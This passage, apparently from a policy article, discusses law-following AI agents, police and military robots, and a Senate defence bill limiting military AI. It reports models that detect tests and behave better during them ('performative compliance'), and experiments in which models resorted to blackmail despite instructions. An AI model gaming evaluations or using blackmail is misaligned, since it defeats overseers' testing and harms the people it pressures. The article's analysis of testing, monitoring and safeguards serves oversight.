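Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal part of the proposal is practical. Spanish law already recognises bodies that are not legal persons but that courts can fine, and British law treats some investment trusts similarly. These trusts need a regulator's approval before operating, and they keep their assets separate. A similar fund for an AI agent could compensate people it harmed, such as the prisoner whose AI warden stopped his medicine. But it would do little to deter a government if taxpayers refilled it.

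Hernandez Delgado doubts that engineers can make the machines obey. Some AI models can recognise when people are testing them and behave better during the test. In experiments that Anthropic described in 2025, models resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts, often despite explicit instructions not to. She warns of "performative compliance", in which an AI agent follows the law during an evaluation and breaks it once supervision weakens.

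If a robot's software can tell when it is being tested, that is a serious problem for any rule that requires proof before use. Suppose a regulator gives the software 1,000 illegal orders and it refuses them all. If the tests resemble real orders and the software treats them the same way, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 0.3% of illegal orders. If the software can detect the tests, the regulator may learn almost nothing about how it will behave on a real operation.

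O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not yet know how to make AI agents reliably do what their users intend, which is a problem for obedient robots as well as law-following ones. Hernandez Delgado proposes tests to catch models that change their behaviour, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model represents itself, and monitoring after deployment, with the power to restrict what an agent can do. For a police robot, a regulator could also require a physical lock on the weapon, which would work even if tests had failed to reveal the software's tendencies. The regulator would have to be independent of the agency using the robot, because otherwise the agency could certify its own machines.

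### Limits before Congress

Congress could settle part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon by writing limits into law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI unless people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment", a vague phrase the Pentagon already uses. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

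The bill's ban on tracking would prohibit some of the same uses as Anthropic's exception for mass surveillance. But the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by changing software supplier, and Hegseth could not object that an unelected company had imposed it. Anthropic's other exception barred fully autonomous weapons, which the bill would not ban.

In mid-June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, and in late October campaigners were still urging Congress to include such protections. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, told NOTUS that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Her provisions are meant to keep people involved in those decisions. They would not require a machine to refuse an unlawful order, and they restrict only the military, so the CIA and the police could still buy robots that obey every order.
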